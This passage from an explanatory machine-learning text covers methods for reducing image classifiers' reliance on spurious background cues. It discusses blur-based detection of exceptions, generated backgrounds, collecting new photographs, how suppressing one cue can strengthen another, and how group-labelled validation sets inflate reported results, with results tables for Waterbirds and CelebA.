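Labelling backgrounds takes work, and somebody has to know that the background is the problem. Other methods try to use the model's behaviour to find the exceptions, such as cows on sand. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network, collects the training pictures it gets wrong, and trains again with extra weight on those. If the first network relies mostly on grass to recognise cows, its mistakes will include many cows on sand. But a network that trains for too long memorises the exceptions and stops getting them wrong, so the first round has to stop at the right time.

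Kumar looks for the exceptions after training by blurring every training picture and checking whether the network changes its answer. The method then splits each label's pictures by whether the answer changed, which gives four groups, and retrains with equal sampling from each group. Grouping the pictures takes two runs of the network per picture and no background labels.

The table shows the results for Waterbirds, in per cent. The last three columns give test accuracy.

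| Group | Training pictures | Answer changed by blur | ERM | Detected groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3 | 99.7 | 97.8 | 96.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 89.7 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6 | 57.3 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 91.9 |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, about four fifths of the gain from true group labels, even though only 169 of the 462 detected pictures were real exceptions. Among the detected pictures of waterbirds, about 39 were on land and 37 on water, so sampling the detected groups equally raised the share of waterbirds on land in training from 1.2% to about 13%, compared with 25% for the true groups.

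Kumar argues that blurring detects the exceptions because the network has memorised them. In this account, the network classifies ordinary pictures by a shared rule that still works after blurring, but it fits each exception through details that blurring removes. A simpler possibility is that blurring removes the details of the bird but keeps the broad colours of the scene, so the network relies on the background. This would change its answer for the exceptions. Both accounts fit the table, but the simpler one suggests that the test could fail for a small cue such as a watermark, which blurring would also remove.

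The experiment covers one dataset, one random seed and one strength of blur. ERM also started from an unusually low 57.3%, so the final 80.8% isn't directly comparable with the scores Luo and colleagues list for other methods. In their table, MaskTune reaches 86.4% on Waterbirds without group labels. It hides the part of each picture that a trained network relies on most, then trains the network further on what is left.

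### Generated backgrounds and new photographs

Repeating the same 56 pictures of waterbirds on land adds no new information. Image generators can supply new pictures, and two methods from 2026 use these generators differently.

Yadav and colleagues keep each bird and replace its surroundings:

1. One program finds the bird and another outlines it.
2. An image generator fills in everything outside the outline, following a prompt such as "lake" or "forest". Each training picture gets four new versions.
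3. A network learns to give two versions of the same bird similar lists of numbers, and versions of different birds dissimilar ones. Since the backgrounds differ, the bird is the most reliable thing to match.
4. Group DRO then trains the network to label the birds.

The method, which still needs group labels, reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds. Without the matching step, it reached 89.6%, below the 91.6% in the same paper for group DRO without generated pictures. DFR scored 92.3%, so generating pictures added very little on this dataset. It helped more on MetaShift, a collection of ordinary photographs sorted by context, where the method's worst-group accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 72.8% for DFR and 67.1% for group DRO.

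SAGE, the method of Luo and colleagues, does not use them. It groups each label's pictures into clusters by how similarly a pretrained network represents them, and teaches an image generator a new word for each cluster. It then generates as many pictures as the training set contains, favouring the rare clusters, and trains a network with ERM on both the real and generated pictures. Finally, after merging near-duplicates, it generates a set with equal numbers from each cluster and retrains the last layer on it, as in DFR.

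SAGE scored 89.5% on Waterbirds, close to group DRO and only 0.8 points above the best earlier method in the table that used no group labels. Its lead on CelebA was larger, 85.7% to 78.0%. The clusters only approximate backgrounds, and some may reflect pose or lighting instead. Both methods also rely on generators trained on huge numbers of other pictures, so they use outside knowledge of what birds and lakes look like.

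Builders can also photograph the missing combinations. In the blurry running example, adding about 270 animals on the unusual background would lower the pooled agreement between background and label from 85% to just under 75%. A classifier trained with ERM would then rely on shape whenever shape and background disagree. Removing the correlation would take 1,400 new pictures in total, half of cows on sand and half of camels on grass. The new pictures should include animals that are far away or partly hidden, to avoid the problem in the fence example.

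Some benchmarks test whether a network trained on photographs can classify cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect and label a few.

### Suppressing one cue can strengthen another

Most of these methods target one cue, but real pictures have several. Li and colleagues, who found the watermarks on cartons, tested such methods in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) on pictures of cars in which both the background and a second object were correlated with the label. Methods that reduced a classifier's reliance on one of these cues often increased its reliance on the other.

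Comparing the log-odds shows how this can happen. Suppose the blurry pictures also contain a water trough for 80% of the cows and only 20% of the camels, independently of the other cues. The log-odds are then 1.73 for the background, 1.39 for the trough and 1.10 for the shape. Any two add up to more than the third, so the best rule is to choose the animal that at least two cues favor.

Now the builders balance the backgrounds, so that each appears equally often with each animal. The background's log-odds drop to zero, and the trough decides every answer because it outweighs the shape. In a new country where the backgrounds are as before but the trough indicates the wrong animal 80% of the time, the original classifier would be right about 70% of the time and the rebalanced one only 20%.

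Balancing the trough as well would fix this, but the number of groups doubles with every added cue. Two labels and ten cues with two values each make 2,048 groups, which is more than the pictures in the running example. Generated backgrounds have the same limitation, because they vary only what lies outside the object's outline. A coloured ear tag that most of the cows wear would appear in every version.

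### Tuning on the failure itself

Every method has settings to choose, such as λ, β or when to stop training. A validation set that resembles the training data favours settings that leave the classifier using the background, as it did for IRM in DomainBed. Many researchers therefore choose the settings that give the highest worst-group accuracy on validation pictures with group labels, even for methods that don't use them in training.

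The table gives the worst-group accuracy, in per cent, that Luo and colleagues report on CelebA with and without this help. LfF (Learning from Failure) is another method that uses the model's behaviour to look for exceptions.

| Method | Group labels for validation | No group labels |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 44.6 |
| JTT | 81.1 | 40.6 |
| LfF | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| MaskTune | – | 78.0 |
| SAGE | – | 85.7 |

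On this dataset, Just Train Twice (JTT) and Learning from Failure (LfF) did worse than standard training (ERM) when their settings were chosen without labelled exceptions. Almost all of their benefit here depended on those labels.

Developers who have group labels can also train on them directly. DFR trains its last layer on group-labelled validation images and scored 92.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.7% for JTT, which used such images only to choose its settings. A method that needs group labels for tuning should therefore have to beat DFR, not just ERM.

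MaskTune and SAGE show that good results are possible without group labels, at least on CelebA and Waterbirds. But researchers who work on these benchmarks already know which groups are difficult, and that knowledge can influence the design of a method even if no labels are used in training. People who haven't noticed a spurious cue in their own images, such as a trough in the cow pictures, lack that knowledge, and they can't tell from their validation score whether they have chosen the wrong settings.
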